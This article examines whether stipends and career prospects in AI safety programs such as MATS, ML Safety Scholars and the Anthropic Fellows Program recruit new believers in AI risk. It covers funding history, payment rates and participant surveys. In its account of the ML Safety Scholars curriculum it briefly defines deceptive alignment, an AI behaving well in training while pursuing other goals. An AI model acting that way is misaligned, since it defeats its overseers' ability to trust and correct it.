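# Stipends and Career Prospects as Inducements in AI Safety Programs

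## What AI safety programs are, and what it would mean for money to recruit believers

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers try to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend, test them for dangerous abilities, and look for ways to keep a system under control if its goals turn out wrong. Others work on policy, such as laws, standards and international agreements. An AI safety program is a reading group, course, camp or fellowship meant to bring people into this work. Many programs have paid participants a *stipend*, which is a payment for taking part rather than a wage for a job, and have offered the prospect of a funded career afterwards.

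Most of the people who fund and organize these programs hold an *AI risk belief*, the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that preventing it is a top priority. A person can accept the first part of this belief without the second. For example, a computer science student may grant that extinction is possible and still think malaria is more pressing. Someone who accepts neither part can still do good safety research because the problems are interesting or the job pays well. The same training also prepares people for *capabilities work*, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Donors therefore have reason to care what participants believe as well as how many attend.

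### How effective altruism came to pay for the field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement devoted to doing the most good with one's resources. Many of its early donors gave to global health. Some members came to think that preventing human extinction would do even more good, since every later generation depends on it, and they ranked advanced AI high among the possible causes of extinction.

The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), grew out of the same circles. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers, traces it to a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first AI safety funding to 2015. The field was tiny and short of talent, so the early money went mainly to talent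 pipelines and young research centers. In 2019 the funder gave a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, who wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for safety careers. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research fellowship. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and admits 4–7% of applicants.

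In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, gives the usual argument for spending money on recruiting people rather than on research. Suppose you can spend some time on safety work yourself, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their life. The second option adds almost a whole career to your own. Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as able as you are. It also assumes that the friend would not have taken up the work anyway, and much of the case for stipends depends on that assumption.

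Coefficient Giving remains by far the biggest funder. The team Bergal works on gave over $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, and university groups. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the next largest funders as Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn. That last fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund was the usual source of funding for individuals and very new projects. When its parent body, EA Funds, announced the fund's closure and a successor in August 2026, it reported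 that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

Funding was plentiful in 2021 and 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a second large foundation alongside Open Philanthropy. It shrank after FTX collapsed in November 2022, then grew again. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, if the year continues as it began, over $1 billion in 2026. These totals include research budgets and salaries, so they are a poor guide to the size of any stipend.

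The same page describes grant recommendations of more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, which bear on career prospects because both organizations employ people in the field. One donor can therefore pay for the introductory course, the fellowship after it and much of the salary at the end. A student's career prospects in AI safety depend to a large degree on the plans of a few foundations.

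### From reading group to job

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), which a participant in a training residency posted on EA's main web forum, describes the usual route into AI safety work. People first hear of AI risk through videos, books, friends or a university group. Some begin to care about it, often after a conference or a retreat. They then learn skills and choose a job.

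Reading groups come near the start of the path into AI safety work. Typically, four to six people meet with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after a couple of hours of reading about why advanced AI might be dangerous and what researchers propose to do about it. BlueDot runs online courses. Later programs are more practical. ARENA teaches the engineering side of machine-learning research, SPAR gives people a remote research project under a mentor, and MATS and similar fellowships let people do research under an established figure. The jobs that follow are on AI companies' safety teams and in nonprofits, universities and government.

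The overview advises people with no experience to try BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR before MATS, where they would have little chance of being accepted. Some people get stuck moving from one fellowship to the next, which the overview attributes mostly to the difficulty of getting a job.

Some people join this route later, from other careers. A commenter under the same post, a mid-career employee of a grantmaking foundation, had known vaguely of AI safety for years but got serious about it after seeing Coefficient Giving advertise jobs on LinkedIn. Coefficient Giving rejected the commenter's application, and the commenter then completed a BlueDot course. The prospect of a job seems to have drawn this person in. But the commenter gives much of the credit to an old classmate at Coefficient Giving who sent links and kept in touch, and mentions the competitive pay only as a reason such advertisements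 spread widely.

A stipend's role depends on where on this route it is offered. Reading groups study the arguments about AI risk, so someone who joins for the money will at least hear them. Research fellowships mainly teach research. The overview suggests setting aside time in fellowships to explain why the risks matter, but expresses doubt about whether this would do more good than harm. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an outside academic study, treats career advising and prize competitions as ways the field develops and passes on its core ideas, alongside web forums, forecasting and research papers. If that is right, people often get career help and encounter the belief together, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

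### What a payment can do

A stipend can let someone who is already convinced take part. A student who already worries about AI but needs to earn money over the summer can take a fellowship only if it pays. She learns new skills there, and her belief stays the same.

Money can also attract people who remain unconvinced. According to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, many participants in research programs "don't actually care that much about reducing existential risks", and may later prefer a job at an AI company to one at a research organization. The author gives no count and admits that some of the problems listed are speculative. The participants' indifference also doesn't show that the stipend drew them, since a good mentor and a line on a CV are attractive too.

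Money can also attract an unconvinced person who later comes to believe. In the simplest version, the person attends for the stipend and is persuaded by the arguments, though spending time with believers, or hoping for a job among them, might also contribute.

*Selection* means that a program's participants hold the belief because people who already held it applied, or because the organizers admitted such people. *Conversion* means that the program caused a participant to adopt a belief they did not hold before. *Strengthening* means that a participant already leaned towards the belief and holds it more firmly afterwards. Strengthening is likely to be common. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* encourages would-be recruiters by saying that many people already worry about AI, so nobody has to start from scratch.

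The eight short career histories that Bergal collected include something like each pattern. Max's is a case of selection, because he decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and had to go well, long before he met anyone who worked on it. Adam had always thought superintelligence would be frightening but expected it after his death. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made close friends there, and grew more convinced as language models improved. Aric left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal, which looks like conversion, although he had already been helping to build EA groups. Bergal chose all eight because she thinks their work has a high impact, so her list excludes anyone who took a stipend, was not persuaded, and went into an unrelated career.

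Her team's 2023 survey has the same limit. Of 329 people who already worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a program or organization that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers, and 25% named a university group. That is good evidence that programs influence the careers of people who end up in the field, but it doesn't show that programs change their beliefs, since a person can change jobs because of a belief they have held for years.

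Adam's story shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Language models would have improved whether or not he joined the group. The right comparison is with the *counterfactual*, which is what a participant would have done or believed without the program or its stipend. The program and the stipend have different counterfactuals. If a student would have come unpaid and the readings persuaded her, she changed her mind because of the program, not the stipend.

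A *marginal participant* is someone who takes part only because of the stipend or the career prospect. The *minimum acceptable stipend* is the lowest payment at which a person would still take part. It is zero for a student who would have come unpaid, and above zero but no higher than the program's stipend for someone who comes because of the stipend. Marginal participants include believers who could not otherwise cover their rent as well as skeptics who like the hourly rate, so the term does not imply greed.

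### An invented program with forty participants

A hypothetical program has 40 participants. Of these, 25 would have come unpaid. The other 15 are marginal participants, of whom 10 needed the stipend to make time for it and 5 came for the money. At the end, 32 of the 40 hold the AI risk belief, and the organizers report that 80% of participants now take the risk seriously.

Here are two histories that would both produce this figure.

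| Group | People | Believers before, no conversion | Believers after, no conversion | Believers before, several conversions | Believers after, several conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have come unpaid | 25 | 23 | 23 | 18 | 22 |
| Needed the stipend to afford the time | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Came for the money | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 40 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 32 |

In the history without conversion, the stipend helped nine believers attend who otherwise could not have, and it changed nobody's mind, including those of the five who came for the money. In the other history, eight people came to believe. If the program caused all eight changes, four were still not due to the stipend, because those people would have come unpaid. The other four were marginal participants, who would not have come without the stipend, so they are the believers whom money recruited.

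The number of believers at the end equals the number at the start, plus those who gained the belief, minus those who lost it. A closing count gives only the first of these four numbers. A count of 32 could also result from 30 believers at the start, six gains and four losses. Any number of the five who came for the money could be believers at the end, from none to all, because the other 35 participants could account for anywhere from 27 to 32 of the total.

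Telling the histories apart would require measuring the same people's beliefs before and after the program. The first measurement should come before they fill out the application form, since applicants who know what the organizers think have a reason to sound convinced. The questions should cover both parts of the belief and ask how strongly people hold each one, because yes-or-no answers would not show a belief getting stronger.

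The organizers would also need a comparison group, because people change their minds about AI without any program. Suppose they had drawn the 40 participants by lot from 80 suitable applicants, and that among the 40 left out, 24 held the belief at the start and 27 at the end. Then about three of the eight changes among participants would probably have happened anyway. The program might account for the other five, but with groups this small, a difference of five people could easily be luck. A lottery for places tests the program as a whole. To test the stipend, the organizers would have to offer it to a random subset of the applicants they accept, and follow everyone offered a place, with or without the stipend, including those who declined.

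Finally, researchers need to find and question the marginal participants, those who came for the money. If applicants are asked for the lowest stipend they would accept, some may name a high figure in the hope of more pay, and others may name zero to seem devoted. It would be better to ask anonymously after the last payment. Even then, a single cohort would provide little evidence, because if five people came for the money, each of them would move the result by 20 percentage points.

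When places are scarce, as they are at MATS, a stipend can also affect who else gets in. If the invented program had paid nothing, its 15 marginal participants would have stayed away, and 15 others might have taken their places. Suppose those 15 were believers with savings. In the version of the example with several conversions, the stipend would then have raised the number of converts from four to eight but lowered the total number of believers at the end of the program from 37 to 32.

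## What the programs offered, from 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, programs paid from $500 for two months of weekly reading to $3,850 a week for full-time research. A student can do the reading without giving up much, but full-time research replaces a job. The programs that pay for full-time research look mainly for people who show promise as researchers.

### Why funders had so much to spend

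The philosopher William MacAskill explained where the period's money came from in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He had helped found effective altruism (EA), and in its early days he lent the Centre for Effective Altruism his life savings of £7,000 so that it could pay its staff. By 2022, Open Philanthropy's main donors had potential assets of $14 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away almost all of it.

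MacAskill estimated that spending only the yearly return on this wealth would mean giving away about $2 billion a year. He thought even that would be hard, because fields such as AI risk had few organizations that could use such sums well. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation, hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill concluded that frugality mattered less than it used to, and that funders should be more willing to pay for something just to find out whether it worked. He also warned that grants were still hard to get, since the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications in its recent open call.

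MacAskill thought that recruitment in particular had paid off. He estimated that EA had spent about $200 million and gained more than $30 billion in potential donations, a ratio of 150 to 1. A large part of the $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished later that year, though MacAskill thought the ratio looked very good even without FTX. He did not discuss paying students to join reading groups. But a $500 stipend would have looked cheap to anyone who accepted his figures, since a million dollars pays for 2,000 stipends and one rich donor among the recipients could repay the cost.

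### Payments for reading and short courses

Around 2021 Penn EA, the effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania, tried paying students $500 to take part in its introductory fellowship. Student groups' "fellowships" are reading groups, usually with about eight weekly discussions of roughly an hour each. Penn's covered EA as a whole, including AI risk. When students asked why a club was paying them to learn about EA, one facilitator usually answered that people who took the ideas seriously often went on to important careers, including in AI alignment, the part of safety work that tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend.

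In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered the same amount for a more demanding program, an eight-week online course called Intro to ML (machine learning) Safety. Participants spent five to ten hours a week watching lectures, reading papers, completing written assignments and attending a 90-minute discussion. Eligible students who completed the course got $500, which the organizers hoped would let more people study the subject. The course required a solid background in deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. Anyone with that background could probably have found better-paid work, since at ten hours a week the stipend comes to $6.25 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

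McIntyre, who had spent five years starting new programs at 80,000 Hours, announced an eight-week online program in *Non-Trivial Fellowship*. It offered a $500 scholarship, a bigger sum for a teenager than for an adult, to people aged 14 to 20 who had not yet started university. Fellows would start their own research, policy or entrepreneurial projects, and the best projects would share up to $30,000 in prizes. McIntyre said that applicants needed no background in EA, and that it mattered more whether they could become interested in a project that might change the world. He proposed to judge the projects on their progress, promise and presentation, so a fellow could presumably win with a project unrelated to AI.

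### Stipends for a whole summer

ML Safety Scholars ran for nine weeks in the summer of 2022 and took 30 to 40 hours a week. According to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, each undergraduate would receive $4,500 on completion. Those with other commitments in the last week could skip the final project and receive $4,000. The money came from the Future Fund's regranting program, which let other people choose where some of the foundation's grants went.

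Most of the teaching covered general machine learning. For the first five weeks, students followed public lectures from MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University, which would be just as useful to someone planning to work on AI capabilities. The next three weeks covered safety, and the last of them included a discussion of existential risk, with topics such as deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Because the stipend came at the end, students who had joined for the money or the free tuition still had to work through the safety material to get paid.

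The organizers wanted undergraduates who were interested in doing safety research later, but they assumed no knowledge of machine learning. When a commenter suggested announcing the program earlier in the year, an organizer agreed but saw some advantage in a late deadline, because it left room for people who had failed to get other summer positions for lack of machine-learning skills. The stipend would have mattered a lot to these students, who might otherwise have had no paid technical work that summer.

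MATS, then run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), made a much larger offer that summer to people much further along. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) sets out the terms. Participants spent four weeks reading and discussing a research agenda, for about ten hours a week, and then two weeks working with a mentor in a "research sprint" that tested whether they suited the work. They received $6,000 for completing both stages. If the sprint went well, they moved on to eight weeks of research in Berkeley and received another $16,000 at the end. The program also paid for their housing and office space.

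An applicant could not count on the whole $22,000. A commenter worried that cautious students would not apply, for fear of turning down another summer job and then failing the sprint. Kidd and colleagues believed that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked contacts, colleagues, financial stability or a tolerance for risk. On this view, a stipend mainly helps people who already want to do the work.

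Kidd and colleagues described the ideal MATS applicant as someone with research experience, a "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI alignment research", and as much knowledge of the field as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on the risks of artificial general intelligence. So most MATS participants would have met the arguments about AI risk before they received any money from the program. The stipend could still have influenced them earlier, because a student who hears that MATS pays $22,000 has a reason to take the reading course first, even if nobody pays her for it.

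### Scholarships, travel and dinners

The Atlas Fellowship made the most generous offer of 2022. In April it announced a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program for about 100 school students. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund each gave $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, so 100 full scholarships would have used half of the $10 million total.

The scholarship could be spent only on education. *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, an English school's account of four pupils who won places, describes it as up to $50,000 towards university tuition. The course, in California, lasted only ten days. A weekly rate would not be a useful measure of the award, which resembles a university scholarship more than a payment for time.

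Atlas advertised well outside EA. *For high schoolers* (2022), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced a notice by Leopold Aschenbrenner that began with the $50,000. The notice then described the program as "big-picture thinking about science, philosophy, and the future" and did not mention AI. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the founders told students they wanted to free them from worrying about money, deadlines and impressing others. They also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student who got in, although nominations played no part in admissions.

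Open Philanthropy was more specific about its own aims, classing the grant under its work to increase the number of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. But the Atlas Fellowship did not concentrate on AI, at least in 2023, its second year, when it had cut the scholarship to $10,000. The core teaching that year covered reasoning, markets and mathematical modeling, among other things. The risk from artificial general intelligence was an elective, as were climate change and ending poverty. Some students surely applied for the money, but they could have completed the program without studying AI risk. Atlas began to wind down in November 2023.

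EA groups and funders also spent freely on retreats, flights and dinners in 2022. These are harder to put a price on than stipends, and they may affect people differently, because a student can take a stipend and have little to do with the people who paid it, while a student who attends a free retreat spends a weekend with them. MATS combined a stipend with this kind of social contact, since participants lived near one another and went to networking events with Bay Area safety researchers. If some participants became more convinced over the summer, the people they spent time with might explain the change just as well as the money does.

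MacAskill worried about how such spending looked. He wrote that if someone lives on rice and beans and gives away part of their income, he takes seriously their claim to be morally motivated. Someone who flies business class may be just as serious, but an outsider can't easily tell. Luxury could also put off the idealistic students whom EA most wanted. Paying students to attend a program raises a similar problem. A student who gives up eight evenings for nothing is probably interested in the subject, but the organizers can infer less about one who gets $500 for it.

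### The offers in 2026

MATS still pays stipends, though at a lower weekly rate than in 2022. It offered $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and $5,000 a month for ten weeks in its first autumn cohort. The rate will rise to $6,400 a month for the winter 2027 cohort, which runs from January to April. All three offers include housing, meals, travel and a separate computing budget. Winter fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month. More than 80% of applicants receive it, so many fellows are paid for most of a year.

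MATS has also begun to offer something closer to a job, a Residency for experienced researchers, including professors and senior people from industry who want to move into AI safety. In August 2026 it advertised compensation of $155,000 to $285,000, apparently per year, with health insurance, a pension and up to $25,000 for relocation. Residents stay for six months to two years. MATS asks applicants what they would do without a place, which will give it at least a self-reported counterfactual for each of them.

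Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, started its Fellows Program later and pays more. For the first cohort, which began in 2025, it offered 10 to 15 people $2,100 a week for six months of full-time safety research. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic's careers site listed $3,850 a week, an increase of 83%. Those fellowships were for 40 hours a week over four months, which comes to roughly $67,000 in all.

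The stipend may have risen again since. A job aggregator's copy of an Anthropic listing shows $4,615 a week for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, but Anthropic's program page has no figure and refers applicants to the job listing. The program has grown to more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic may also hire fellows. In the careers listing, it told applicants that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, but that it did not guarantee anyone a job.

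### How the rates compare

The table leaves out the Atlas scholarships and the Residency. The weekly rates for the last two MATS cohorts are converted from the monthly stipend. None of the pay figures include housing, meals or travel.

| Offer | Payment | Per week | Stated hours per week | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn EA reading group, about 2021 | $500 for about 8 weeks | about $63 | not stated | – |
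| Non-Trivial Fellowship | $500 for 8 weeks | $62.50 | not stated | – |
| Intro to ML Safety, 2023 | $500 for 8 weeks | $62.50 | 5–10 | $6.25–$12.50 |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | $4,500 for 9 weeks | $500 | 30–40 | $12.50–$16.70 |
| SERI MATS, training and sprint, 2022 | $6,000 for 6 weeks | $1,000 | 10 in training; sprint not stated | – |
| SERI MATS, research, 2022 | $16,000 for 8 weeks | $2,000 | not stated | – |
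| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $1,250 | not stated | – |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month for 10 weeks | about $1,150 | not stated | – |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month for 12 weeks | about $1,480 | not stated | – |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort, 2025 | $2,100 a week for 6 months | $2,100 | 40 | $52.50 |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | $3,850 a week for 4 months | $3,850 | 40 | $96.25 |

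The organizers of ML Safety Scholars called their $4,500 stipend comparable to the pay for undergraduate research, which seems about right. In 2022, summer research places at American universities commonly paid roughly $500 to $600 a week, while software interns at the largest technology companies often earned roughly $40 to $60 an hour. A student who could get one of those internships would have given up a lot of money to join ML Safety Scholars. For a first-year student with no such prospects, or someone living where $4,500 buys more, the program could have been the best-paid option available. It was fully remote, so students could join from anywhere.

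MATS was closer to the internships. If participants worked 40 hours a week in the sprint and the research period, each of its 2022 payments works out to $50 an hour, not counting free housing. On the same assumption, the winter 2027 stipend is about $37 an hour. The current Anthropic rate is well above what most interns earn, but the program also takes mid-career engineers, who may be giving up much larger salaries.

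Hourly rates are less informative about reading groups. If Penn's readings took two hours a week, its students earned about $21 an hour, more than participants in ML Safety Scholars. But the total was only $500, which students could earn alongside their courses and any other job. Someone might well join for the money alone, with no thought of a career in the field, and would then spend most of the paid hours reading and discussing the organizers' ideas.

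A research stipend has to cover living costs for months, and in return the program gets research. Applicants must usually show technical or research ability, and in 2022 MATS also expected them to know the field's arguments already. Some participants still would not take part without the stipend, because they could not afford an unpaid summer or would have taken a better-paid job elsewhere. But they spend most of their time in the program on experiments and papers, so the stipend has fewer obvious ways to change what they believe.

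### What participants had to do, and what they had to believe

None of these announcements required participants to agree with the organizers to be paid. The Center for AI Safety paid for completing a course, and ML Safety Scholars added $500 for a final project. In 2022, MATS made its larger payment conditional on getting through the sprint.

Several programs looked for a particular motivation in applicants. MATS wanted a strong desire for an alignment career in 2022, and Anthropic lists being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" among the signs that someone may be a good fit. This is close to asking for the AI risk belief, although a person can want to reduce a risk without ranking it above every other problem. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. When it launched the program, it welcomed newcomers to the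 field who had "a genuine commitment to / interest in" developing safe AI, and interest is a much lower bar than commitment.

Notices to students can make the requirements seem even lower. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office to graduating students, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, alongside an interest in Anthropic's mission. MATS's description of the people it seeks for winter 2027 covers reasoning, research potential and policy experience, but not motivation. MATS does state its own view that reducing the risks from powerful AI is among the world's most urgent challenges.

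Screening for motivation favors applicants who are convinced, but also those who only sound convinced. A participant who hopes for more money after the program has a reason to keep sounding convinced. In 2022, for example, MATS let its mentors decide which scholars would receive further funding.

MacAskill saw a similar danger in EA as a whole, that people might come to believe "whatever will help them get funding". He guessed that deference to people with a reputation for being smart was an even bigger problem. As a partial remedy, he suggested having more funders with different views, citing the Future Fund's regranting program as an example. That program spread funding decisions among more people, including the decision to pay for ML Safety Scholars, but all the money came from one foundation.

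## What participants said about the money and their beliefs

Two programs surveyed past participants about their stipends. In 2022, ML Safety Scholars asked its graduates whether they would have come without the stipend, and whether the program had changed how important they thought AI safety was. In 2023, MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. Both surveys went only to people who had finished the program, so neither includes anyone who turned down a place because the stipend was too low.

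### The ML Safety Scholars survey

More than 450 people applied to ML Safety Scholars and just over 100 got in. Of those admitted, 41 dropped out and 63 graduated, according to program manager Thomas Woodside's report for the Center for AI Safety.

The organizers had advertised on EA's main forum, through EA student groups and online courses, and on LessWrong, a forum that discusses AI risk at length. Unsurprisingly, about 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

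All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey at the end of the program. The organizers ensured this by withholding the final stipend until each student confirmed on a separate, named form that they had completed the survey. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could lose money by giving an unwelcome one. Some students may still have answered favorably out of kindness to the people who had taught them for ten weeks.

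Most of the graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, and five said it was their main motive. Woodside had hoped to support students who could not go a summer without income, without attracting many who came mainly for the money. He thought the five were "a small price to pay" for more than 30 motivated graduates who otherwise couldn't have come. The survey partly supports this view, since nearly all the graduates said they wanted to learn about machine-learning safety in particular. But some of those who would not have taken part without the stipend may simply have chosen a better-paid internship instead.

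Forty-four of the 63 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. The other 18 presumably had not changed their minds. They could include students who already thought no problem was more important, as well as students who were not persuaded by ten weeks of arguments.

The students had met those arguments mainly in weekly readings, such as Joseph Carlsmith's essay on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and in the safety part of the course. That part took about two weeks instead of the planned three because the deep-learning material was so hard. Woodside wrote that he should have included more of the counterarguments and would now add Katja Grace's. Some of the 44 might have changed their views less if he had included more.

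### How many of the 44 could be converts?

"More important" could mean that graduates adopted new beliefs or that they came to hold existing ones more strongly. The published totals do not show which graduates gave this answer, but they limit how many could have been new to the ideas. Of the 63 graduates, 90% had earlier contact with EA or AI safety. Only 57 graduates would round to that percentage, so six had no earlier contact. Even if all six were among the 44 who gave this answer, the other 38 had met the ideas, or at least people who hold them, before the program began.

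The same reasoning applies to other groups. The table shows the smallest and largest number of the 44 who could have belonged to each. "Most" graduates must mean at least 32.

| Group of graduates | Size | Fewest among the 44 | Most among the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contact with EA or AI safety | 57 | 38 | 44 |
| No earlier contact | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Had read a book on AI safety | about 42 | 23 | 42 |
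| Had completed a reading group | about 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Would not have come without the stipend | at least 32 | 13 | 44 |
| Came mainly for the stipend | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Having heard of an idea is different from believing it. "Some interaction" with EA might mean attending one free dinner. Someone could also read a whole book about AI risk without being persuaded, then change their mind over a summer of coursework, and they would still be counted among the 38. The limit therefore applies only to how many graduates could have first heard of the ideas through the program. In principle, many more could have first accepted them there.

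Most of the 44 still seem more likely to have strengthened a view they already held than to have been converted. People who find an argument silly don't often read a book about it and then sign up for 30 to 40 hours a week of related study. Any increase in concern was also enough for a student to answer "more important". A student who already thought AI was one of the world's most serious problems, and had become surer of it, would give that answer. So would a student who had moved AI from fiftieth place to fortieth on a list of problems and was nowhere near being a convert.

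The fifth row of the table is the survey's closest evidence on whether money recruits believers. At least 32 graduates said they would not have come without the stipend, and 44 said they left thinking AI safety more important than when they arrived, so at least 13 said both. At most six of them could have been new to the ideas. The survey does not show whether any of the 13 lacked the AI risk belief at the start, or whether the five who came mainly for the money changed their views at all.

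Woodside also tested whether gender, year of study or region predicted who said that AI safety had come to seem more important, or who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 50%. He found no significant link for either answer. First- and second-year students were more likely than older ones to say that the program had made them think they were a good fit for safety research, but not significantly more likely to say that the problem had come to seem more important. The latter result is weak evidence against the idea that the youngest students are the easiest to persuade, because with 63 people only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

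### Cheating and dropping out

Woodside suspected 19 students, nearly one in five of those admitted, of plagiarizing assignments. This surprised him because he had assumed that people involved in EA would not cheat. At least two seemed to have enrolled with no interest in the subject, planning to copy every assignment. He expelled them without paying them a stipend.

He thought the stipends had probably increased plagiarism, since students had money at stake. But most of the cheating he describes seems to have come more from desperation than from planning. Students who struggled with the work plagiarized more often, deadlines were tight, and he had been slow to grant extensions. One student he spoke to did not seem to know the rules for programming assignments. He found no significant relationship between plagiarism and whether a student had a background in EA. If the people who came only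 for the money were those with no prior interest in EA, there might have been some relationship, but the program admitted so few students without that interest that he could easily have missed a weak one.

Only graduates took the survey, so the 41 who dropped out are missing from every figure above. Thirteen gave personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the course harder or more time-consuming than they had expected. Eight had plagiarized. Four never submitted the first assignment or got in touch. Woodside's list of reasons does not include disagreement with the arguments about AI risk, but a student who had stopped finding the subject important might well have said they wanted to spend the time on other things.

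Among the graduates, 70% thought AI safety was more important than before. The dropouts' answers are missing, so the share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the dropouts thought this, to 82%, if all of them did.

Woodside wrote that the real test would be a second survey, planned for the following spring, on what the graduates were doing and how the course had helped them. Graduates would have had less reason to please anyone by then, because the survey would have come after their last payment. No results seem to have been published.

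It would also have needed a comparison group, because many people with no connection to the program began to worry about AI in the few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The best of the about 350 applicants the organizers had turned away would have made a reasonable one.

### The lowest stipend MATS alumni would have accepted

In summer 2023, MATS scholars received grants of $40 an hour from AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit. MATS then asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, including the 35% who said they would have participated without a stipend. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour.

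MATS and AI Safety Support cut the rate to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for winter 2023–24. They chose this figure because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni surveyed, was more than double the average minimum, and was still above what comparable academic programs paid. Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, then adopted the same rate for its winter programs.

About 35% of the alumni said they would have come unpaid, another 50% wanted up to $4,800 a month, and 15% wanted more. So about two thirds were marginal participants by their own account, which is similar to the "most" at ML Safety Scholars, even though MATS recruits people much further along in their careers.

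MATS estimated that the lower rate let it take about 18 more scholars than it could have at $40 an hour. This is plausible, since ten weeks of full-time research cost $12,000 a scholar at the new rate and $16,000 at the old one. The money that paid the 63 winter scholars would have paid only about 47 at the old rate. MATS had 60 scholars in the research phase the previous summer, so the cut kept the program at about the same size in a winter when it was short of money.

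The drawbacks of the cut are harder to see. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. With 429 applicants that winter, MATS could fill every place, but the lower stipend may have kept away people who were more able or more motivated than those who came.

MATS asked some of the alumni who had named low figures to explain them. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could go back to, and the free housing, food and office space. Some expected to earn little while they moved into AI safety. A minimum of zero can therefore reflect savings as much as devotion to the cause.

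One of the alumni who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend had been useful as a signal that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people". The survey can't measure this effect. Someone who says they would have done MATS for free already knows it is good, but a year earlier they might not have opened the application form for an unpaid summer program from an unfamiliar organization.

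MATS itself noted two other problems. Alumni answer knowing how much they got out of the program, whereas applicants have to guess. The survey also couldn't include people who turned the program down because the stipend was too low, since they never became alumni. Both problems make the average minimum an underestimate for everyone who might apply. Alumni have also already received their own stipends, so naming a small figure doesn't reduce what they get.

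MATS added that such a survey would miss people put off by the pay, whatever the stipend. That is true, and it was a fair reason not to let the problem block a cut from $40 to $30, for which the alumni's answers were probably a decent guide. The survey is a much worse guide to the effects of paying no stipend. Applicants with no savings would drop out first, and they could make up a good part of the talent.

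A later survey gave a similar result. In the first half of 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs answered questions about their careers, and 30% said they would have participated without a stipend. The survey report gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, the rate MATS had earlier reported for the following winter, whereas $40 an hour would be about $6,400 a month. This possible error doesn't affect the 30% figure.

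The drop from 35% to 30% is too small to count as a change. The response rate is a more serious worry, because only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni answered. The 30% of respondents willing to come unpaid are about 22 people. Among all alumni, the share could be anywhere from 14%, if all the nonrespondents had wanted a stipend, to 68%, if none had.

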